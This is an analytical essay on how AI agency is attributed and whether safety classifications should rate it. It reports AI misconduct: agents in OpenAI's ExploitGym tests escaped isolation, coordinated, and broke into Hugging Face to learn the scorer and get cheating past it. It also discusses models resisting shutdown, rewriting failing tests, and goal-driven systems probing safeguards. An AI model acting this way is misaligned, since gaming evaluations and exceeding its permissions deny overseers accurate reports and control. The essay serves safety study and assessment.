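Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, plans ahead when it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Representations of possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. After a first line ending in "night", for example, "light" and "bright" might both be active. Because a language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, one might have expected it to write the line without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

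The researchers then suppressed the representation of one rhyme word and inserted another, which changed how the line ended. Making the same change elsewhere in the text had no effect. These results are good evidence that the model was using what it represented at the line break. Studying the mechanism raised apparent agency in this case, because someone who knew only that the model produces one token at a time might reasonably have denied that it looks ahead.

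Later studies suggest that other models do this less consistently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in more than ten sizes. In all three, they could predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they replaced that activity to test whether it mattered, only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The other models apparently had the information but didn't use it in this way.

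*What's the plan?* reports that, in many models, researchers could change the rhyme by steering the model's internal activity. This may be compatible with Ma and Rui's result, because a model can respond to a strong added signal for a rhyme even if it does not normally depend on such a signal.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. To count as planning, a representation must help cause both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". Some models passed this test in simple cases, and removing the representation changed what they wrote. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, such as "light" at the line break, but even large models seldom planned far ahead, so the rhyme could have little effect on the words leading up to it.

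### A plan inside a game-playing network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, which makes planning ahead valuable. But a neural network might also play well without planning, by reacting to familiar positions, much as Block's imaginary table looks up its replies.

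In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. It was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a model of the game to plan with. The researchers found information in its internal activity that a planner would need, then traced how plans formed there. When they altered a plan, the network's behaviour changed. During training, the plans appeared when the network began to benefit from extra computing time, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

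The Sokoban network's method looked much like a search that explores several routes at once, working forwards from the starting position and backwards from the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew that their program searched because they had written the search. Nobody had written one for the Sokoban network, so studying it revealed a reason to call it an agent, one that its designers could not have found by reading their code.

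This result goes further than the theorem by Richens and colleagues, because altering the plan showed that the network was using it. But Bush and colleagues studied one type of network in one game, and their account of its search method is qualitative. They also did not show whether the network would change its plans if the rules changed, for example if every box slid two squares when pushed. Changing its plans in response to new rules would be closer to what the strict causal definition of an agent requires.

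### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of automatically scored hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The main model involved was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

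OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they found a way to generate the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them get a cheat past this check.

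METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, compared with about 30 for solutions or records. The two motives were often hard to separate, because a record of another attempt could also contain clues about the scoring.

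OpenAI's scorer did not include the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. An observer who knew only that they wanted a high score would have predicted that they would do so immediately. Their days of extra effort make sense once the observer also attributes to them a false belief about the scorer. Dennett's intentional stance is meant to provide this kind of explanation.

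The correction also changes what one would predict, because an agent that wanted the answers could stop once it had them, while these agents already had the answers and carried on. On either account, they were pursuing a high score by means that nobody had asked them to use. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did, although one agent refused to take part.

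It is less clear whose goal it was. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the others. One might describe this as 1,200 agents cooperating or as one group agent with many parts, and the choice of description affects whether the sacrifice looks rational. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by helping, and some agents gave this as a reason.

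One reason to be cautious about METR's account of the motive is that it relies heavily on what the agents wrote, and researchers disagree about how well such text reflects the process that produces a model's behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but reliance on the hint appeared in the model's reasoning only 20–30% of the time. METR also had no time to check the 100 classifications in detail, and it did much of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

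The agents' actions partly support METR's account. They spent days developing ways to make cheating look legitimate, which would have been pointless if they had only wanted answers. One leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's computers and their tasks. But the record of that coordinator ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have stopped running.

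The investigators could not run the main model again with different instructions, as the DeepMind researchers had done with Gemini, because OpenAI had restricted access to it even for its own researchers. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that any removal of information important to its conclusions is noted in the report.

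### How fully models pursue a given goal

A model can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these two causes. It defines goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given, so a weak model can be more goal-directed than a strong one.

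In a hypothetical example, a model finds the right facts 90% of the time when that is its whole task, and draws the right conclusion from given facts 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it should succeed about 81% of the time at a task that requires both. If it succeeds only 54% of the time, it is achieving two-thirds of what its abilities seem to allow. A model that is worse at both parts might also score 54% while making full use of its abilities.

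The study applied this idea to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This is evidence against assuming that every capable model determinedly pursues whatever goal it is given. But the models may not have lacked willingness, because combining two skills may itself be a skill, and a model without it would look less goal-directed than it is.

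*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that a lack of ability can look like a lack of goal-directedness. It first tests what an agent can do, then changes the environment and gives the agent tasks with several goals. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour. The study also looks for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity, but Ma and Rui's results show that finding such information does not establish that the model uses it.

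Scores from early 2025 may be a poor guide to newer models. OpenAI called the main model in the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model", and its agents kept working on impossible tasks for days. This is a good reason not to assume that later models fall short of their goals in the same way, although it is not a measurement on the same scale as the earlier scores.

### Which view each result favours

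| Case | What changed with closer study | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | A drive to survive became less plausible than a drive to finish the task | Pattern, with some support for the causal view |
| Claims of scheming | Much of the evidence turned out to be weak | Ignorance, but only as an account of why people over-attribute agency |
| Rhyming couplets | At least some models choose a rhyme early and use that choice | Causal |
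| Sokoban | Changing an internal plan changed the network's behaviour | Causal |
| Hugging Face | Understanding the scorer replaced stealing answers as the likely main motive | Pattern |
| Measured goal-directedness | Most models used only part of their abilities towards a goal | Pattern |

The ignorance view fits the scheming case best, because observers saw a hidden agenda partly through not having ruled out more ordinary explanations. It fits the Sokoban and rhyme cases worst, because what researchers learned about the mechanisms made it more reasonable to describe each system as working towards something. A defender could reply that full understanding would still remove the appearance of agency, but the view would then yield no prediction about the partial understanding that people actually achieve.

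The pattern view explains why we can revise the motive we attribute to a system and still regard it as an agent. "It wants to survive" and "it wants to finish the task" are rival descriptions of a model that resists shutdown, and the second better predicts that the model will comply once the task is done. The causal view adds a reason to distinguish information that a model contains from information that it uses, because altering the information would change the model's behaviour only if the model uses it.

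These cases cannot show how often closer study raises or lowers apparent agency, because nobody selected them at random. Researchers tend to investigate alarming or impressive behaviour, and studies that find planning may attract more attention than studies that look for it and find none. The cases also involve different kinds of study. Changing a prompt can show that a model was credited with the wrong motive without explaining how its network works. Tracing how a model produces one rhyme leaves most of its other behaviour unexplained.

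## Whether a safety classification of AI should have a level for agency

An assessor has to classify an AI system for safety before all the facts are known. If the classification includes a rating for agency, closer study may later raise or lower that rating even though the system hasn't changed, as happened with the models that resisted shutdown or planned rhymes. New evidence can change any rating, so this alone is no reason to leave agency out. The more important question is whether knowing how much agency a system has would change what the assessor does.

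Williams and Yampolskiy's 2021 scheme is a useful test case because it has no scale called agency. They don't explain the omission, but they use the word when they justify their ratings, and two of their scales cover much of what other people mean by it.

### Four scales and what they trigger

The scheme rates an AI system from 0 to 3 on autonomy, goal complexity, escape potential and human-likeness (termed "anthropomorphization"). Several level 3 examples are artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

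| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Escape potential | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none (an if-statement) | No goal-seeking (conventional software) | None (conventional software) | None (a calculator) |
| 1 | A limited, well-understood optimisation process (an image classifier) | Basic goal-seeking (numerical optimisation) | May meet its goal in unexpected and unwanted ways (genetic algorithms) | Surface features, such as a name or a human-looking body (robotic pets) |
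| 2 | Has goals and interacts repeatedly with an environment (reinforcement learners) | Finds sub-goals and may exploit flaws in its reward (reinforcement learners) | Intentionally tries to hack its environment (advanced reinforcement learners) | Speech or movement that supports the illusion (Alexa) |
| 3 | Acts independently on its own motivation (humans, AGI) | Can seek self-improvement and hide its goals (humans, AGI) | Has the ability and drive to defeat most security (AGI) | Can pass for a human in unrestricted conversation (AGI) |

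Autonomy and goal complexity come closest to agency. Human-likeness describes the impression a system makes, so it is closer to a cause of apparent agency.

How well people understand a system affects its rating on both of the scales closest to agency. Level 1 autonomy requires a "well understood" process. Williams and Yampolskiy say a thermostat's goals are so comprehensible that "we hardly consider them goals". This accurately describes how people talk, but it is an awkward basis for a safety rating, because understanding a goal does not remove it. They also place GPT-2, an early language model, at level 1. Engineers understood how they had trained GPT-2 much better than what the trained network was doing, so whether it was "well understood" depends on which of the two the phrase refers to.

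Amazon's recommendation algorithm shows the same problem. It scores only 1 for autonomy, on the grounds that it does not exhibit agency, but 2 for goal complexity, because it uses deep learning, which is hard to inspect, and so could misbehave in confusing ways. That is a good reason for a low observability score, but it does not show that the algorithm's goals are complex. A rater who agreed with Kenton and colleagues might also dispute the 1 for autonomy if the algorithm, like the content recommender discussed earlier, learns from data on how people reacted to past recommendations.

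The scheme also rates the setting in which people use the AI, including observability and the "knowledge gap", which compares how well people understand a technology with how widely they use it. Williams and Yampolskiy combine the knowledge gap with the energy available to the system to estimate how bad an accident could be. A medium-energy system, such as a small factory, gets H4 if the gap is high, which means high damage that may reach future generations. If the gap is medium or low, it gets M3, which means medium damage that reaches bystanders but not future generations.

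This rating is supposed to improve as people learn more, because technologies tend to fail less often and less badly as they mature. An assessor who also lowers the autonomy rating because of what people have learned counts that learning twice.

The ratings then trigger precautions:

| Rating | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Any of the four scales at level 2 or higher | Cybersecurity that treats the AI as a weak human adversary, staff training on AI hazards, an ethics board |
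| Any of the four scales at level 3, or likely to get there | An air gap (no connection to outside networks), strict rules for interacting with the AI, an ethics board, advice from AI safety experts |
| Fast effects, with poor observability or little human attention | Monitoring, unless the effects are trivial |
| Failures that are hard to correct in a system that has to stay on | A backup system that does not use AI |
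| Significant possible damage to bystanders or future generations | An ethics committee |
| High possible damage | Conventional safeguards and human oversight |

Only the first two rows depend on what the AI itself is like. The others would apply to a simple program in a dangerous place, such as the controller of a welding robot.

### The Roomba, Tay and HAL 9000

Williams and Yampolskiy applied the scheme to the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, and to HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They rated HAL twice, once using what people in the story knew before HAL killed members of the crew and once with hindsight.

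| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Escape potential | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| HAL, before the killings | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| HAL, with hindsight | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |

The Roomba's scores of zero are debatable. It maps a room, moves, senses what has changed and moves again, which looks like repeated interaction with an environment, and Chai and Railton thought such a machine had some claim to being an agent. A rater who took the definition literally could give it a 2 for autonomy, but the manufacturer would then have to set up an ethics board and treat the vacuum cleaner as a weak human adversary. A zero has more sensible consequences, which suggests that raters may choose a level partly by which precautions seem reasonable.

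The Roomba also shows that a system with no agency on the scheme's scales can still hurt someone. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that its movement could cause at most about $200 of damage. They later learned that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. They acknowledge that this was worse than they had thought possible. An agency rating would not have improved their estimate, because the robot was only cleaning the floor.

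Tay failed because Twitter users manipulated it into producing hate speech, which didn't require Tay to want anything. Williams and Yampolskiy rate it 2 for autonomy, because it interacted freely with users and learned from how they wrote, but only 1 for goal complexity. They suggest that a person should have checked each tweet before Tay posted it, because of its speed and poor observability. They also say that its autonomy rating called for an ethics board, which might have foreseen the trouble. Checking each tweet is the precaution that would most clearly have stopped the hate speech, and it came from the speed and observability ratings rather than from autonomy, the rating closest to agency.

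Of the three, only HAL's ratings changed as people learned more, and they went up. Escape potential rose the most, from 0 to 2. The 0 was based on the engineers' assurance that HAL was "perfectly safe", and the 2 on what HAL did when the crew planned to disconnect it. This is the opposite of what the ignorance view predicts, because the crew learned that HAL had secret motives and could plan.

However, the crew learned about HAL's behaviour and aims, not its mechanism. HAL's single observability rating is 1 out of 5 because people could interact with it only by talking to it, and it could lie. Someone who had read HAL's code before the mission might have given it the higher ratings from the start. HAL is also fictional, and its creators decided that it really had motives. The example therefore shows that the scheme allows ratings to rise with understanding, but it doesn't show how often this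 happens with real systems.

It is less clear that the higher ratings would have saved anyone. HAL's rating of 2 for autonomy already qualified it for cybersecurity measures and an ethics board. A 3 would have added an air gap, but HAL killed people using controls that the ship's designers had given it. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend an easier way to shut HAL down and regular checks for anomalies, though they are not sure that either would have prevented the deaths. They blame a combination of "high degrees of agency", poor observability, great trust and unrestricted control of the ship. They therefore count agency among the causes, although they have no scale for it.

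### What other schemes rate

An earlier scheme for classifying AI failures, by Scott and Yampolskiy, uses "agency" quite differently. There it means the cause of a failure, which can be accidental, negligent, innocuous or malicious. Tay's failure would presumably count as malicious because the users meant to corrupt it. Anyone combining records from the two schemes would need to remember that "agency: malicious" describes the cause of the failure, not the chatbot.

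Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give a system a profile of four separate ratings. INSYTE, a framework for both traditional and agentic AI systems, uses eight dimensions. Feng and colleagues instead ask what role is left for the user.

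| Scheme | What the rater records | Place of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and Yampolskiy | The cause of a failure, its consequences and other features | The intention, or lack of it, behind the failure |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Four levels for the AI, with separate ratings for its setting | Spread over autonomy and goal complexity |
| Shavit and colleagues | Complexity of goals, complexity of the environment, adaptability, independent execution | The name for the combination |
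| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A profile instead of one level |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer | Separate from autonomy, which is what they rate |

These differences affect which systems rank highest. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, efficacy is how much a system can affect its environment, so moving the same planning program from a simulated warehouse to a real one changes its profile. Under the 2021 scheme, the move would mainly change the estimate of possible damage, while the four levels for the AI could stay the same. Both approaches are reasonable, but "high agency" in one report can't be compared directly with "high agency" in another.

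With a single level, readers also can't see how the rater weighed one capacity against another. A profile like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rates each capacity separately, so readers can decide how to weigh them.

### Safeguards against a system that pursues goals

The best argument for an agency level is that a system that pursues a goal, unlike a passive fault, can look for a way around a safeguard. Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are weak points, a model Williams and Yampolskiy describe in their account of accidents. Harm occurs when the holes line up and something passes through every slice.

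Suppose each of three slices has one hole, placed at random in one of ten positions. A fault that travels in a straight line gets through only if all three holes are in its path, which has a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. Repeating the same fault in the same place every day makes no difference as long as the holes stay where they are.

Now suppose a system is trying to reach the other side, can try one place after another, and keeps its progress after each slice. It will get through in at most 30 attempts, ten per slice, and in about 16 or 17 on average. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of faults will therefore not stop this system unless someone limits its attempts.

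An alarm that shuts the system down at its third failed attempt cuts its chance of getting through from certainty to 1%. The system can then make at most two mistakes over all three slices, and only 10 of the 1,000 equally likely arrangements of the holes allow it to get through within that limit. The alarm would not help against the single straight-line fault. An assessor who knows that a system pursues goals therefore has a reason to spend money on detecting failed attempts rather than on a fourth slice.

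Real safeguards are not this simple, and a system may not know that it has reached a slice or be able to try again. But the example shows that including an agency level in a classification could provide information about how the protection is likely to fail.

Another argument for including a level for agency comes from larger risks. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* examines the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's well-known argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. It divides his premises into two groups. The first is that transformative AI systems will be agentic and aware of their strategic situation, and the second is that such systems will end up disempowering people. Carlsmith's later premises are conditional on the earlier ones, so his argument does not apply to a system that is not both agentic and strategically aware. Someone worried about this kind of catastrophe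 would therefore want to know which systems have both properties.

That supports screening the most capable systems for agency, but not necessarily giving every product a level from 0 to 3. The risk from a vacuum cleaner does not depend on whether it is at level 0 or 1. An assessor who used agency to screen for danger in general would also miss harm from systems with very little agency, such as the robot that caught a woman's hair.

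One reply is that assessors can assume an adversary in every case. Williams and Yampolskiy already do something like this when they estimate maximum damage by asking how much harm a malicious person could do if they took control of the AI. That person supplies all the agency needed, so the estimate does not depend on how much agency the AI has.

But this is an upper limit, and Williams and Yampolskiy expect accidents to almost always do far less harm, since most AI failures are not malicious. Preparing every system for the worst case would be expensive. A company with fifty AI systems and enough staff to run simulated attacks on only five has to choose which five to test, and possible damage is only one consideration. If two systems could do equal damage, it seems better to test the one that changes its methods when something blocks it.

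### Ratings that fall while the danger stays

The people who rate a system often work with it and get used to it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a theory of accidents in which a good safety record makes organisations complacent, and they gradually come to treat risky behaviour as normal. Everyday practice drifts from the written procedure because people find quicker ways to work. The organisation discovers how far practice has drifted only when something unusual happens and it needs the procedure again.

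Suppose a team gives an AI agent access to its customer database. In the first month, the staff read every change before approving it, and several surprise them. By the sixth month, they know roughly what the agent will do and approve its changes without reading them. If asked to rate its agency, they may well give a lower number than they would have in the first month, even though the agent can still do everything it could do then and they now watch it less closely.

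Familiarity does not always bring understanding either. Williams and Yampolskiy cite automation research that found that operators pay less attention to a system and understand its behaviour less as it takes over more of the work. An agency rating that falls under these conditions could reflect boredom rather than better understanding. Similarly, the claim that HAL had never made a mistake discouraged its operators from doubting it.

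A supporter of an agency level can reply that this is an argument against bad ratings. The team could base the rating on a fixed test, such as blocking the agent's usual route to a harmless goal and seeing whether it finds another. If the agent finds another route in both the first month and the sixth, its rating stays the same, even if the staff have become bored with it. Someone who holds the causal view would recommend this kind of test anyway. The team could also have outsiders do the rating, or forbid lowering a rating without new test results.

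These rules would help with drift, but they make the level more work to apply, and the test has to be repeated as the system changes. An agent that fails to find a second route this year may find one after an update. The staff would also have to avoid lowering the rating just because they can now explain how the agent finds its second route, since explaining this doesn't make the agent less able to get around an obstacle.

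Explanations can also mislead. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion. They argue that an AI is easier to fix if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives misleading information. A plausible but false account of an agent's reasoning may lead an assessor to mistakenly raise the agent's observability score and lower its agency score.

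Of the three views of agency, only the ignorance view implies that a system's agency rating should fall just because people become more familiar with it. On that view, the rating only restates how much people don't know about the system, so a safety classification can leave it out.

### Whether other ratings already cover agency

Even if raters were perfectly consistent, an agency level might tell them nothing new. Under the 2021 scheme, the precautions for the AI itself depend on the highest of its four levels:

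level that sets the precautions = max(autonomy, goal complexity, escape potential, human-likeness)

A fifth scale for agency would change the result only if a system's agency rating were higher than its other four ratings. Tay's highest rating is 2, so its agency rating would have to be 3 to make a difference, and it is hard to see why anyone would rate it that high. In general, a system with a high agency rating would have goals and act on its surroundings, which would already give it at least a 2 for autonomy.

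This objection is convincing against adding a fifth scale and changing nothing else, but less so against an agency level with its own precautions. A voice assistant that sounds human and a program that deliberately hacks its environment can trigger the same measures, because each is at level 2 on some scale. Cybersecurity against a weak human adversary makes sense for the hacking program, but not for an assistant that reached level 2 only because it sounds human. An agency level could trigger a limit on failed attempts, for example, and the human-likeness level could trigger a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

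A broader version of the objection is that an agency rating adds nothing useful to ratings of observability, access and capability. HAL was dangerous because it was clever, controlled the whole ship and could hide what it was doing. Once an assessor has recorded these facts, adding that HAL was an agent may seem unnecessary.

One way to test this is to look for two systems that match on all three ratings but would fail in different ways. Suppose a company installs the same language model twice, with the same access to its database and the same complete logs. The first installation answers each question with a single database query. The second has the goal of finding customers who owe money, and it keeps working until it has a list. If a safeguard blocks a query because it would reveal private addresses, the first installation returns an error message, while the second may try to get the addresses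 from the delivery records.

The two installations have the same model, access and logs, so they would ordinarily get the same ratings for capability, access and observability, yet only one is likely to test the safeguard repeatedly. A rating for agency therefore seems to add information that is not in the other three ratings. Assessors also have to rate the whole installation, because a developer could turn the question-answering version into the other one with a short program that feeds its results back to it, and a rating of the model alone would not reflect the change.

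The assessor needs to know whether a system changes its method while aiming at the same result. An opponent of an agency level can propose asking only whether the system runs in a loop, on the grounds that raters will agree on this more easily than on agency. But a program that resubmits the blocked query every minute for a year also runs in a loop, and it will never get the addresses. The opponent can add a question about changes of method to the form, but the form will then contain a fairly good test for goal-directed behaviour under another name.

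Beard compares agency to personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that questions about whether someone is the same person over time are really questions about other facts, such as psychological connections. Beard thinks that when we investigate a system's agency, we similarly want to understand how it makes decisions and acts on them, and that "agency" is a convenient summary that can fail in some cases.

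If this is right, assessors should record the underlying facts wherever they can. A form that records whether the system retries, whether it changes its method and whether it can act without approval is more useful to an engineer than one that records only "agency: 2". The agency level is still a useful summary for people who will not read the whole form, such as a manager deciding which of fifty systems to examine first. It becomes a problem when it replaces the details, or when someone treats it as independent evidence alongside them.

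### One coding agent under two schemes

Raters could easily differ over Claude Code, for example. This is Anthropic's tool for programmers, and it lets a Claude model read and edit the files in a software project, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. The user can choose to approve edits and commands as they come up or give permission in advance. The ratings below are hypothetical, but each follows a defensible reading of the scheme by Williams and Yampolskiy.

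| Scale | Cautious reading | Strict reading | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | None: it has a goal and interacts repeatedly with the project |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 3 | Whether to count an ability to hide goals that researchers have seen in other models |
| Escape potential | 1 | 2 | Whether rewriting a failed test so that it passes is an unwanted shortcut or an intentional hack |
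| Human-likeness | 1 | 3 | Whether to rate the plain screen in which it runs or whether its writing could pass for a person's |

Here "cautious" means reluctant to credit the system with more than its ordinary work shows. On that reading, the highest level is 2, so the company using Claude Code needs cybersecurity measures, staff training and an ethics board. On the strict reading, it needs an air gap, which would stop the tool from working because the model runs on remote computers.

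Much of the disagreement comes from the word "ability" and from changes since 2021. Williams and Yampolskiy expected that only something like AGI would pass for a human in unrestricted conversation, so they attached their strictest precautions to it. If a model can pass for a human but still needs help with other tasks, the human-likeness scale may require an air gap for a harmless chatbot. Goal complexity is harder to settle. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days making cheating look legitimate. This is some evidence that current models can conceal what they are doing, but it comes from different systems than this tool.

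A third rater might draw the boundary between the AI and the larger system differently. Williams and Yampolskiy encourage assessors to repeat parts of the analysis with different boundaries. If "the AI" is only the language model, which turns text into more text, it resembles their GPT-2 example and could get 1 for autonomy. If "the AI" also includes the files and commands, it gets 2. Readers therefore need to know which boundary the assessor used to interpret the score.

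Under the scheme by Feng and colleagues, raters would also differ because the same tool can fall at several levels depending on how someone uses it. A programmer who divides up the work with the tool and edits the code alongside it is a collaborator. If it does the work but stops for permission at risky steps, she is an approver. If she grants every permission and leaves it to run unattended, she is at most an observer. Two raters who agreed about everything the model can do could still give it different levels because they had watched different programmers.

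The settings do not fully determine the user's role either. A programmer who presses "approve" two hundred times a day without reading anything is officially an approver, but the agent has about as much freedom as it would with no one supervising it. To rate this case well, someone has to look at what she does, which takes longer than reading the settings.

A company could sensibly use both schemes, because they inform different decisions. Ratings of the model's goals and escape potential help staff decide which commands the tool should ever be able to run, while the user's role helps them decide who should be watching. Averaging the two would be a mistake, because a high level on one does not make up for a low level on the other.

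### Agreement between raters and prediction of incidents

Williams and Yampolskiy's three cases illustrate how to use their framework but don't validate it. They rated the cases themselves, and did not report whether independent raters would choose the same levels or whether systems with higher levels go on to have more incidents. They say further work applying the framework and its precautions to real systems would show where it helps and where it does not.

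Testing agreement takes more than counting how often raters match. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 systems belongs at level 2 or above for agency. They both say no to 80 systems and yes to 5. Only the first person says yes to another 7, and only the second says yes to the remaining 8.

They agree on 85% of the systems, which sounds good. But since both usually say no, they would often agree by luck. One says yes 12% of the time and the other 13%, so if their answers were unrelated, the expected rate of agreement would be:

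0.12 × 0.13 + 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.78

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

(0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = about 0.3

On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.3 is poor for a rating that decides who needs an ethics board. Of the 20 systems that at least one rater put at level 2 or above, the raters agreed on only 5. A study could make any agency scale look reliable by including many easy cases such as calculators, so the sample should consist mainly of difficult cases such as coding agents.

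High agreement among raters would not show that the level is useful for safety either. They might all give a robot a 2 because they are misled by its friendly face. Researchers would have to record the level in advance and then compare it with what happens.

Williams and Yampolskiy's incident data cannot show this. They reviewed 92 incidents from a public database and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. People supplied the malice in six, for example by manipulating bots or faking a video of an official. In the other two, the AI itself could be seen as malicious. A computer-controlled opponent exploited a bug to overpower players of a video game, and bots on Wikipedia kept undoing one another's edits. Williams and Yampolskiy attribute both incidents to goals people had given the systems.

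Two out of 92 is about 2%, but this is weak evidence that agency hardly matters. The count may miss incidents in which goal-seeking was important, because an agent can do harm without malice, for example by knocking over a vase on its way to clean something. It also dates from 2021, when few systems could pursue a goal for long outside a game or simulation. And it leaves out how many systems of each kind people were using. If agents made up 1% of all systems and caused 2% of the incidents, they were twice as prone to incidents as the average system, but if they made up 10%, they were much less prone to them than average.

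Even with complete records, precautions taken in response to the ratings would complicate any test of whether the ratings predict incidents. If a high rating leads a company to watch a system more closely, that system may have fewer incidents than one with a low rating, and the scale will seem to have no predictive value even though it helped prevent incidents. Researchers could avoid this by rating systems without telling the operators, but withholding a warning about a dangerous system would be hard to justify. It would be more practical to compare systems that have the same safeguards and check whether those with higher ratings try to get past them more often. This would also test the main argument for having an agency level, and if the safeguards protected only harmless targets, researchers would not have to wait for an accident.
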